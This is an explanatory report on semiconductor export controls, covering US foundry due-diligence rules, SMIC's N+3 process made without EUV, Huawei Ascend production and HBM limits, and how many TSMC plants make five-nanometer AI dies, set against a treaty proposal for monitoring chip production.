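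The foundry has to send BIS a quarterly report on its sales to authorized designers. The report lists the designer's name and address and the chips and quantities sold. It also includes a vetting form with questions such as whether the buyer seems to be paying too much or has given a freight company as the final destination. BIS placed this duty on foundries because only a few can make controlled chips, while there are many more designers and packagers.

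The other two ways depend on the number of transistors. If the foundry packages the chip itself outside China, it can certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If another company packages the chip, that company can certify the number, provided it is one of 24 approved packagers. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

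The count is an estimate that needs no access to the customer's design:

transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

With the measured density of N5, about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, the limits work out as follows:

- Apple's A14, at 88 mm², has an estimated 12 billion transistors and passes.
- NVIDIA's H100, at 814 mm², has an estimated 112 billion and fails. NVIDIA's own count is 80 billion, but the formula uses what the process can achieve, and AI chips are less dense than that.
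- A single die reaches 30 billion at about 218 mm². With WikiChip's higher density estimate of 171 million, it would reach the limit at 175 mm².

The rule adds up the transistors on all the dies in a package. AMD's MI300X, for example, has eight computing dies of about 115 mm², each with an estimated 16 billion transistors, for a total of about 127 billion. A foundry that looked at only one die would see nothing unusual. BIS accepts reports only from packagers it has vetted, because the total is reliable only if the packager reports it accurately.

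The foundry rule took effect in January 2025, with compliance required from January 31. The Trump administration left it in force, as Miller & Chevalier confirmed in mid-2026, but stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader rule from the same week that would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the pause in enforcement never covered sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery.

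BIS has delayed one part of the foundry rule. From April 13, 2026, authorized designers were supposed to apply for full approval, after which they would keep their status for only 180 days while BIS reviewed them. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. A designer that applies on the last day could therefore remain authorized until the end of June 2027 without a decision.

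Enforcement is harder to judge than legal status. Miller & Chevalier describes large penalties in 2025 and 2026 for equipment, design software and sales to Huawei, but none for a failure of foundry due diligence.

### The tighter rule of November 2026

BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, and narrowed the ways to avoid these controls. Designers can no longer rely on a transistor count if they or their parent company are in a country that already faces licensing for AI chips. These countries include China and Israel. An Israeli company can't become an authorized designer, so its orders face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Chinese company isn't eligible for approval.

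Press accounts differ on how far the change goes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports that even a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM is no longer exempt from the presumption. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) quotes regulatory text that still refers to transistor-count criteria. Both can be right, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change depends on where the designer or its parent company is based. A low transistor count still helps designers in some countries, but not those in China.

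A Chinese phone company's N5 processor the size of Apple's A14 would have easily passed the transistor test in October 2026. But from November 19, the foundry must presume that such a processor is an AI chip unless an approved designer certifies its performance. Nikkei Asia reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that TSMC put several shipments to Chinese and other designers on hold while it checked them. TSMC has not confirmed the report.

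The same rule also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a license to supply AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. BIS also now requires a license for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

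### Licenses for the H20 and H200

While BIS tightened its control of foundries, the Trump administration repeatedly changed its policy on selling NVIDIA's chips to China. In April 2025 it required an export license for the H20, which NVIDIA had designed not to need one. By August it had agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

In January 2026, BIS (2026) ended the presumption that it would deny licenses for more powerful chips and began to consider applications case by case. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, but the B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of roughly 40,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000. Both chips are made on N5-family processes, probably at the same plant, so the rule distinguishes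 between chips of the same manufacturing generation.

An applicant also has to show that the buyer has adequate security and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip. Another condition is that making chips for China must not divert foundry capacity from similar or better products for American customers. Wafer supply is unlikely to be the main difficulty, since a million H200s would take less than 5 percent of TSMC's five-nanometer output in one quarter. Packaging and HBM were much scarcer in 2025, but the finished H200s NVIDIA already had in stock would need no new capacity.

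These licenses make the purpose of the foundry rules less clear. An H200 has far more computing power than the chips Sophgo could have ordered, yet NVIDIA can now apply to sell it to China openly. The two policies are still compatible if the US aims to control which buyers get chips and how many, rather than to stop supply altogether. A license records the buyer and the quantity, which the US government can't reliably learn from an order placed through a front company.

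### Do the foundry rules work?

The strongest evidence that the controls worked is that Huawei's AI accelerators still used 7 nm-class dies in 2025, five years after the company lost access to N5. Other causes contributed, including the restrictions on equipment for Chinese fabs, but if Huawei had been able to order from TSMC, it would almost certainly have moved its AI chips to N5 when NVIDIA did.

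BIS also has good reason to base the presumption on things a foundry can measure. A customer can lie about what a chip is for, but the foundry knows the chip's node and die area. If the presumption had been in force when Sophgo placed its orders, TSMC would have needed a reliable transistor count or a license before shipping the dies. That would have required someone to check, though it would not have guaranteed a correct decision.

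Critics object most to the rule's breadth. An industry source told Nikkei Asia that the November version covers phone processors, autonomous-driving chips and other consumer chips, and would delay many young companies in Asia. The 16/14 nm threshold dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new, but many harmless chips have since lost their simplest way to pass. BIS could reduce the harm by approving designers quickly. However, it had already postponed its deadline by eight months, and Miller & Chevalier found that BIS was processing license applications more slowly on average than before.

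China can also obtain AI computing power in ways that no foundry can block. NVIDIA is an approved designer, so TSMC has no reason to hold its orders, and a buyer in Southeast Asia can resell the finished servers to China months later. Chinese companies can also rent the chips without importing them. The November rule addresses these routes with provisions on data centers and on five more countries. Those provisions rely on exporters and data center operators to know their customers, which is the same problem TSMC had with Sophgo.

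Some critics argue more broadly that cutting China off from foreign foundries speeds up its efforts to build its own. Whether that drawback outweighs the benefit depends on how well Chinese fabs can manage without EUV machines.

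## 2020 to 2026: Chinese production without EUV machines

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has no EUV machines and makes its densest chips with DUV immersion machines. It has made denser chips this way than many outsiders expected. But making a working phone chip doesn't prove that SMIC can make AI dies several times larger at a usable yield. Even with a good yield, China might still be unable to turn those dies into finished AI chips in large numbers.

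### How to print lines closer than DUV allows

In one exposure, the best DUV machines can print lines at a pitch of about 72 nm, while N5's tightest wires have a pitch of 28 nm. One way around the limit is to print every second line, shift the pattern slightly and print the rest in between. This works only if the second exposure lands exactly in the middle of the gaps, so for the densest layers fabs prefer self-aligned double patterning (SADP), which needs only one exposure to place the lines:

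1. The fab prints parallel lines, called mandrels, at twice the pitch it wants.
2. It coats them with a thin, even film that also covers their sides.
3. It etches straight down. This removes the film from all flat surfaces and leaves a thin wall, or spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
4. It dissolves the mandrels. Two spacers remain for each one, at half the original pitch.
5. It uses the spacers as a mask to etch the layer below.

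Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses the spacers from the first round as mandrels for a second, so each printed line becomes four.

SMIC uses both methods on N+3, its most advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut through an N+3 chip at the laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis and inferred the method for each layer from the spacing and widths of its lines:

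| Layer | Final pitch | Method | Pitch the machine has to print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 32 nm | Quadruple | 128 nm |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple | 130 nm |
| Second wiring layer | 38 nm | Double | 76 nm |
| Third wiring layer | 40 nm | Double | 80 nm |

To make N5's wires, which have a 28 nm pitch, with quadruple patterning, a DUV machine would need to print a 112 nm pitch, which is easy for it. Resolution alone therefore doesn't rule out a five-nanometer process without EUV. The difficulty lies in the number of extra steps and the precision they require.

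### What the extra steps cost

Spacers form closed loops around the mandrels, and the method produces only parallel lines. The fab needs more exposures to cut the loops into separate wires, and each cut must remove part of one line without damaging its neighbours. If lines and gaps are equally wide, the edge of the cut has a margin of error of a quarter of the pitch, which is 10 nm at a 40 nm pitch and about 8 nm at a 32.5 nm pitch.

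That margin shrinks if the cut is misaligned or too large, or if the lines are unevenly spaced. Suppose a fab prints mandrels 20 nm wide at a pitch of 80 nm and adds spacers 20 nm thick, so that all the gaps are 20 nm. If the mandrels come out 22 nm wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. A second round of spacers carries this error over and adds more. Ahmad and Wagner measured wire widths that alternated between 21.5 and 24 nm on the lowest wiring layer of N+3.

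Extra steps also take time and create more chances for defects. WikiChip estimated that a version of N5 without EUV would need 115 masks instead of 81. If each mask layer took one day, the 34 additional masks would keep a wafer in the fab almost five weeks longer. If each added layer ruined 0.5 percent of the dies, all 34 would ruin about 16 percent.

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that running a five-nanometer process without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography accounts for about 30 percent of processing costs, so the total would rise by a little under 20 percent. Lower yield could easily add more to the cost of each working die. If the share of working dies also fell from 60 to 40 percent, each one would cost about 80 percent more altogether.

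### From N+2 to N+3

SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips by 2022, but its next process, N+2, attracted far more attention. In September 2023 Huawei launched a phone with the Kirin 9000S, a processor that SMIC had made on N+2 using foreign-made equipment. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) noted in *Introduction to AI chip making in China* that TSMC had reached volume production on an equivalent process in 2018, Samsung in 2019 and Intel in 2021.

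Patel, Ahmad and Xie rejected some commentators' claim that only 10 percent of the Kirin dies worked, partly because the wiring looked clean in cross-section and different phones performed alike. They cited what they called hearsay from contacts in China that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, roughly twice TSMC's defect density. They also predicted that SMIC would have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimeter.

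SMIC's next process, N+3, arrived on that schedule but was less dense. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) reported that SMIC had used it to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. It described N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology and found it "significantly less scaled" than the five-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, published in June 2026, show how large the difference is. They compared N+3 with N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process that uses some EUV:

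| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm | 51 nm |
| Tightest metal pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | 28 nm |
| Height of densest logic cell | 228 nm | 240 nm | 210 nm |
| Logic density, million transistors per mm² | 113 | 108 | 138 |
| Smallest memory cell | about 0.026 µm² (estimated) | slightly larger | 0.021 µm² |

SMIC reduced both the gate pitch and the cell height by about 9.5 percent from N+2, so each logic cell takes up about 18 percent less area. It also saved space by placing the gate contact directly above the transistor's active area, which TSMC doesn't do on N6.

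### Is N+3 a five-nanometer process?

N+3 is about halfway in density between TSMC's N7, at 91 million transistors per square millimeter, and N5, at 138 million. N5 fits 21 percent more transistors than N+3 into the same area.

The case for calling N+3 a five-nanometer process is stronger when the comparison is with Samsung's 5LPE. The two processes have memory cells of about the same size, and 5LPE's logic, at roughly 120 to 127 million transistors per square millimeter, is only 6 to 12 percent denser than N+3's.

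A single dimension can be a very misleading measure of how advanced a process is. The tightest wires on N+3 have a smaller pitch than the 36 nm used in the first processors Intel has shipped on 18A, a much more advanced process. Intel can space these wires more widely because it supplies power from the back of the wafer, leaving the front free for signals.

Chips made on N+3 also need more power for the same performance. In tests that Ahmad and Wagner compiled, the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 drew 4.5 watts. The fastest core in Apple's M1, an N5 chip from 2020, did integer calculations 57 percent faster on about the same power. Part of that lead comes from Apple's better core design rather than TSMC's process.

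N+3 is therefore more fairly labeled "six-nanometer class." SMIC's next process could reach the five-nanometer class. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+4 with a 54 nm gate pitch and 198 nm cells, which would match N5's 138 million transistors per square millimeter. But N+4 would need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer, and they expect the move to it to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3.

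### Large dies on an immature process

The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimeters. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes yields, but the formula used earlier for N5 shows how much die size matters:

| Defects per cm² | 140 mm² (phone) | 400 mm² | 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (hearsay for N+2 in 2023) | 82% | 57% | 39% |
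| 0.25 (assumed) | 70% | 37% | 19% |
| 0.50 (assumed) | 50% | 14% | 4% |

Tom's Hardware reported a yield of about 20 percent for the AI chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer. On a 665 square millimeter die, that would correspond to about 0.24 defects per square centimeter. But the 20 percent figure excludes dies that work but miss their speed or voltage targets, and Cambricon could sell some of those as slower products.

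Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can use N+3 for AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argues that yields on large dies would be too low and that China might continue for reasons of national pride. Epoch AI says in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's plans that SMIC makes the dies for the new Ascend 950 on N+3 and that one version was already in mass production in the first quarter.

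Huawei's design choices make Epoch AI's account plausible. The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters each, down from 665 on the 910C. At 0.25 defects per square centimeter, the smaller dies would nearly double the yield, from 19 to 37 percent. TechInsights may still be right that the chip would struggle commercially without state support, but a government that wants its own supply can accept a cost that a private buyer would not.

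The node isn't certain either. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner still described N+3's benefits for Ascend chips as a possibility. The older 910B and 910C use 7 nm-class dies, some from SMIC and many from TSMC. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960 to use N+3 as well, and the 970, due in late 2028, to use N+4. On this timetable, Huawei would get AI chips as dense as N5 about six years after NVIDIA's H100.

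### Wafer capacity and Ascend output in 2026

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. A capacity of 45,000 wafers a month is 540,000 a year, about a quarter of what TSMC made on its five-nanometer lines in 2025.

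For finished chips, Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. They divide as follows:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

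The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report on Huawei's expectations. Earlier forecasts were lower. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* put the plan's upper limit at 1.6 million dies across all Ascend models, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected fewer than a million chips without new foreign memory, and only 250,000 to 300,000 from Chinese HBM.

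In both the last forecast and Epoch AI's, Chinese HBM supports about a quarter of a million chips. Epoch AI's total is higher because it also includes the 430,000 older chips and the 750,000 units of the 950PR. Epoch AI counts the older chips because it thinks more foreign HBM remained, and the 950PR because Huawei designed it to work without standard HBM.

SMIC has enough wafers for this. The 950PR and 950DT share the same logic die, so 1.07 million of them need 2.14 million working dies. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimeters. Leaving packaging losses aside, the yields in the table above give:

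- about 26,000 wafers at a yield of 57 percent
- about 41,000 at 37 percent
- about 111,000 at 14 percent

Even the last figure is only about a fifth of what SMIC could make in a year at 45,000 wafers a month. That capacity estimate includes older 7 nm-class processes, so the share of N+3 capacity alone would be larger. Phone processors also need some of the wafers.

Other Chinese phone makers have added little to that demand because they could still order from TSMC. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues also believe that Huawei used shell companies to obtain a server processor made on TSMC's five-nanometer process, which would have freed more of SMIC's capacity. The US rule of November 2026 makes orders with TSMC harder to place. If it pushes Chinese phone chips to SMIC, they will compete with AI chips for wafers.

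Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as NVIDIA's H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of NVIDIA's 2026 production of 23 million H100-equivalents. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is 6 percent. Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

### Memory is the tighter limit

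China's supply of HBM depended on Samsung until recently. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues calculate that China obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the December 2024 announcement of the US controls and the compliance deadline. Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei will use up the remaining stockpile in 2026.

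China's main domestic source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. CXMT has plenty of wafer capacity for ordinary memory, but it has to install more equipment to make HBM, which involves drilling connections through the dies and stacking them. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's planned share sale to be the largest ever by a Chinese chip company, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

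Huawei responded by splitting the Ascend 950 into two products. The 950PR handles the stage in which an AI model reads a prompt, which needs a lot of computation but relatively little data from memory. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer.

Demand still exceeds supply. In September 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu acknowledged serious shortages of AI chips, memory and optical modules, according to 田's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* in Taiwan's *United Daily News*. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, blaming a lack of components. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* says that the AI company DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT at one data center, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in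 2026.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease. It estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026 but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will account for more of the gap in computing power between the two companies. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the total computing power of the chips it produces could stay at around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11 percent.

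### Imported machines and Chinese replacements

SMIC has had little trouble buying DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips. In 2023 Patel, Ahmad and Xie pointed out that ASML could still sell and service its NXT:1980 series in China, the same series TSMC had used for its first 7 nm process. They had heard that SMIC would install 15 advanced immersion machines in its first 7 nm fab. At 165 wafers an hour each and 60 exposures per wafer, those could process

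15 × 165 × 24 × 30 / 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers a month

Two years later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues found that some of SMIC's sites could still receive these machines. SMIC had also stockpiled equipment, because Japan and the Netherlands often adopted new US restrictions six months late or not at all.

Stockpiled machines still need parts and maintenance. A worn machine that no longer aligns its exposures to within a few nanometers might still make older chips, but it would ruin layers that need multi-patterning. A ban on servicing would therefore hurt N+3 before SMIC's older processes. The United States restricts parts and software that improve alignment, but suppliers in other countries can fill some gaps. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues cite VAT Group, a Swiss maker of vacuum components that faced no matching Swiss controls.

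China is also developing its own lithography machines. The *United Daily News* article reports that a Huawei-backed start-up has built the country's first advanced DUV prototype, though analysts think it is years away from matching ASML in volume production. Such a machine would make SMIC less dependent on imports, but SMIC would still need multi-patterning for dense layers.

An EUV machine would remove many of those steps. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. A production machine needs a powerful and reliable light source, nearly perfect mirrors and precise control of the wafer, and ASML took many years to combine them. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to be ready until after 2030. In September 2026, Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, confirmed that China's chipmakers still had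 to rely on DUV, according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức.

Huawei hopes to make up for this by stacking layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It already uses the method in a phone processor, the Kirin 9050, but Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip to use it until 2030. Huawei aims for 295 million transistors per square millimeter in 2031, counting the transistors in all the layers. By the same count, AMD's MI450X would reach 460 million in 2026, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

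### Have the controls held China back or pushed it forward?

In 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie of SemiAnalysis wrote that the export controls had failed, calculating that SMIC's first 7 nm fab could supply more than 10 million H100-sized dies a year, even at a 50 percent yield. In 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis concluded that the controls had been effective. They put that year's Ascend output at about 805,000 chips, many of them with TSMC dies. The main change between the two assessments was the restriction on HBM, which was still freely available in 2023.

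The 2025 analysis also contains the strongest argument that the controls work. With enough HBM for every available logic die, Huawei could have made about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2025 and more than 5 million in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is higher than SemiAnalysis had expected under the controls, but half of those chips have slower memory. Chinese negotiators also asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines, which suggests they too saw memory as the main constraint.

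However, the controls gave SMIC a large customer that couldn't leave, which other foundries struggled to find. Huawei had been one of TSMC's biggest customers, but after 2020 it had strong reason to help SMIC improve, first on small phone chips and then on AI chips. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also developed its own chip design software after losing access to American products.

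Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions. This would make controls aimed at one company less effective. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86 percent of China's AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. Huawei already claims to outsell NVIDIA in China but has published no figures to support this.

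*SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes observers who say the shift to Chinese chips is now irreversible, whatever the United States does. SMIC's record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter is weak evidence for this, because the company credited growing demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which don't need its most advanced processes.

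Both arguments can be right, because the controls may well have reduced China's supply of AI chips while speeding up its own chipmaking. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have kept ordering from TSMC, so China would have had more AI computing power and SMIC would have had fewer advanced orders. It is unclear how much the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, because the government had made semiconductors a priority in its plan for 2021 to 2025 before the broad US controls of 2022.

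There is less evidence so far that this industry will end China's dependence. Through 2026, Huawei has relied on foreign memory for a large share of its AI chips, and SMIC has relied on imported lithography machines. Output in 2027 will be a better test, since the stockpiled HBM should be gone by then. If Ascend production keeps growing and teardowns show only Chinese dies and memory, the case that the controls backfired will be much stronger. If production falls back towards the few hundred thousand chips that Chinese HBM can support, the controls are still limiting supply.

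Licensed sales of NVIDIA's H200 could provide more evidence. If Chinese companies can buy the H200 freely and still choose Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei no longer needs export controls to keep its customers. But the Chinese government can pressure companies to buy domestic chips, so sales figures alone wouldn't show which chip they prefer. New N+3 lines with Chinese lithography machines would be clearer evidence, because a foundry can't run those lines at high volume unless the machines work.

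## 2025 to 2026: testing the count of two or three plants

The estimate of two or three plants comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt the development of AI systems much more capable than humans. In their notes on monitoring chip production, Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometer node, "likely only supported by two or three manufacturing plants".

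They give no source for that sentence. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for such a halt, has the same wording, also without a source. The word "likely" suggests an educated guess, and an exact count would not have been easy to make from TSMC's public information. TSMC names its six largest sites, all in Taiwan, and says that together they cover processes from 130 nm to 2 nm, but it doesn't say which site runs which process. Anyone checking the estimate has to combine TSMC's announcements with reports in the trade press.

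The first half of the claim was true when the treaty appeared, since the node supplied 88 percent of AI chips in the first nine months of 2025. Whether the second half was true depends on what counts as a plant.

### Why an earlier paper gave a number below 20

Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, had used a much larger number a year earlier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued that inspectors should track AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because AI chip production needs fewer than 20 fabrication facilities. They cited TSMC's list of its fabs and a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues for that figure.

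The two numbers can both be right because they cover different things. The treaty's number is for one manufacturing step, making logic dies, on one company's node. The larger number is for AI chips in general, which need several kinds of plant. AMD's MI300X, for example, combines 5 nm and 6 nm dies with HBM, which comes from a memory maker's fabs.

A rough count of logic, memory and packaging plants comes to at least 19. TSMC has five buildings for five-nanometer logic, as explained below, and three companies with at least one fab each make nearly all HBM. TSMC also runs 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). Scher and Thiergart don't list the facilities they counted, which may be quite different, since packaging plants are not usually called fabs. Still, 20 is a reasonable order of magnitude for the whole production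 chain, and two or three may be reasonable for its narrowest part.

Later writers have avoided giving a number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, refers to "only a handful" of fabs, packaging facilities, HBM producers and EUV suppliers. ASML is the only EUV supplier, and TSMC alone has 11 packaging plants, so the phrase covers anything from one to more than ten.

### Four ways to count

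TSMC makes N5-family wafers at two sites. The older one, Fab 18 in Tainan, has eight phases by Tom's Hardware's count, four for N5 and four for N3, up from the three that TSMC announced in 2018. The other site is Fab 21 in Phoenix, Arizona, where the first phase makes N4 wafers.

Samsung's plants are harder to count. Its first EUV line is at Hwaseong, South Korea, and in 2020 the company said it would add a five-nanometer line at Pyeongtaek. The claim that both sites still make five-nanometer-class chips is an inference, because Samsung sells several processes from them and industry databases disagree about which nodes it runs. Intel makes Intel 4 wafers at Fab 34 in Leixlip, Ireland. Its newer Fab 52 is for 18A, which is too advanced for this class.

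| What is counted | Number | What it includes | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the N5 family | 1 | TSMC | Certain |
| Sites with the N5 family | 2 | Tainan and Phoenix | Well supported |
| Phases with the N5 family | 5 | Four in Tainan, one in Phoenix | Tainan's four rest on Tom's Hardware |
| Sites with an equivalent process, all companies | 5 | The two above, Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek and Leixlip | Samsung's two are inferred |

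The last row would be at least eight if it counted buildings, assuming one at each of the three sites that don't belong to TSMC. The row leaves out China's SMIC, whose N+3 process falls short of the five-nanometer class.

The treaty's estimate of two or three plants is right only if "plant" means a site rather than a building. Scher and colleagues refer to versions of TSMC's node, which excludes Samsung and Intel and leaves two sites. Their upper figure of three has no obvious basis, although someone could reach it by adding Samsung or by counting only the original phases of Fab 18.

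Production estimates also make it unlikely that two or three buildings could make all of TSMC's five-nanometer wafers. Epoch AI's figures imply that the company made about 2.2 million in 2025, or roughly 183,000 a month. Three buildings would have had to make 61,000 a month each. If Arizona made 25,000 a month, the typical capacity of what TSMC calls a "mega" fab, the four Tainan phases would have made about 40,000 each. That is more than the 28,000 per phase in TSMC's original plan, but about the same as the capacity Tom's Hardware gives for Intel's Fab 52.

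Even a count of buildings assumes that each wafer stays in one building. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) write in the SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that TSMC is moving some process layers to other fabs to free capacity for 3 nm. TSMC describes "flexible capacity support" among its 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. A list of plants by node could therefore miss a building that does part of the work.

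### Which plants make AI dies

TSMC doesn't say which building makes which customer's chips. Fab 18 must have made nearly all the N5-family AI dies sold through 2024, because Arizona had only just started volume production and a finished wafer takes about 10 more weeks to become an accelerator. In October 2025 NVIDIA and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, so from then on both sites made AI dies.

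The Tainan plant is much larger than the Arizona plant. If Arizona made 25,000 wafers a month in 2025, it accounted for about 14 percent of TSMC's five-nanometer output. Its share is probably growing, because TSMC is increasing N4 capacity there by a factor of 1.8 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

AI companies need so few wafers that the Arizona plant could matter more to them than its size suggests. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon together used at most about 400,000 five-nanometer wafers in 2025, or 33,000 a month. With an assumed capacity of 25,000 a month, the plant could have supplied three quarters of that if it had no other customers, but it does have others. An agreement that covered Tainan but left out Phoenix would still miss a plant capable of making a large share of the world's AI dies.

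Neither Samsung nor Intel is known to make leading AI accelerators in large numbers on a five-nanometer-class process, though this may be changing at Samsung. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered NVIDIA's data-center supply chain. They don't give the volumes or name the plants involved. They also expect TSMC's shortage of capacity to push more customers to Samsung and Intel, so a list that includes only TSMC's plants may become less complete.

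### The earthquake of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southern Taiwan, where Fab 18 stands. TSMC reported the next month that it had to scrap some of the wafers in production. It estimated its loss after insurance at about NT$5.3 billion, or roughly $160 million. Its revenue for the quarter was still within the range it had forecast before the earthquake.

At $17,500 per wafer, $160 million would buy about 9,000 five-nanometer wafers, or 2 percent of TSMC's five-nanometer output that quarter. This gives only a sense of scale, because TSMC did not publish the number of wafers it lost or their nodes, insurance covered part of the damage, and it also has older fabs in Tainan.

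The earthquake is good evidence that Fab 18 can recover quickly from a moderate shock, but it provides little evidence about a long stoppage. At the production rates of late 2025, TSMC would lose about 170,000 five-nanometer wafers and 130,000 3 nm wafers in a month without Fab 18. Arizona could replace a small share of the five-nanometer wafers but none of the 3 nm wafers, which TSMC made only in Tainan.

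TSMC has spread its 2 nm production more widely from the start, between Hsinchu in northern Taiwan and Kaohsiung in the south. Tom's Hardware points out that an earthquake or power failure at one site would leave the other running. A contaminated or broken tool in one building would also affect only part of the supply. This helps buyers of AI chips, but it gives a government or inspector one more site to cover.

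### Arizona still depends on packaging in Taiwan

A Blackwell die made in Phoenix can't be used until it is packaged with a second die and HBM. All 11 of TSMC's advanced packaging plants are in Taiwan, at six places between Longtan in the north and Tainan in the south. The company has only plans for packaging in Arizona, so in 2026 a die made in the United States normally has to cross the Pacific before it can become part of an accelerator.

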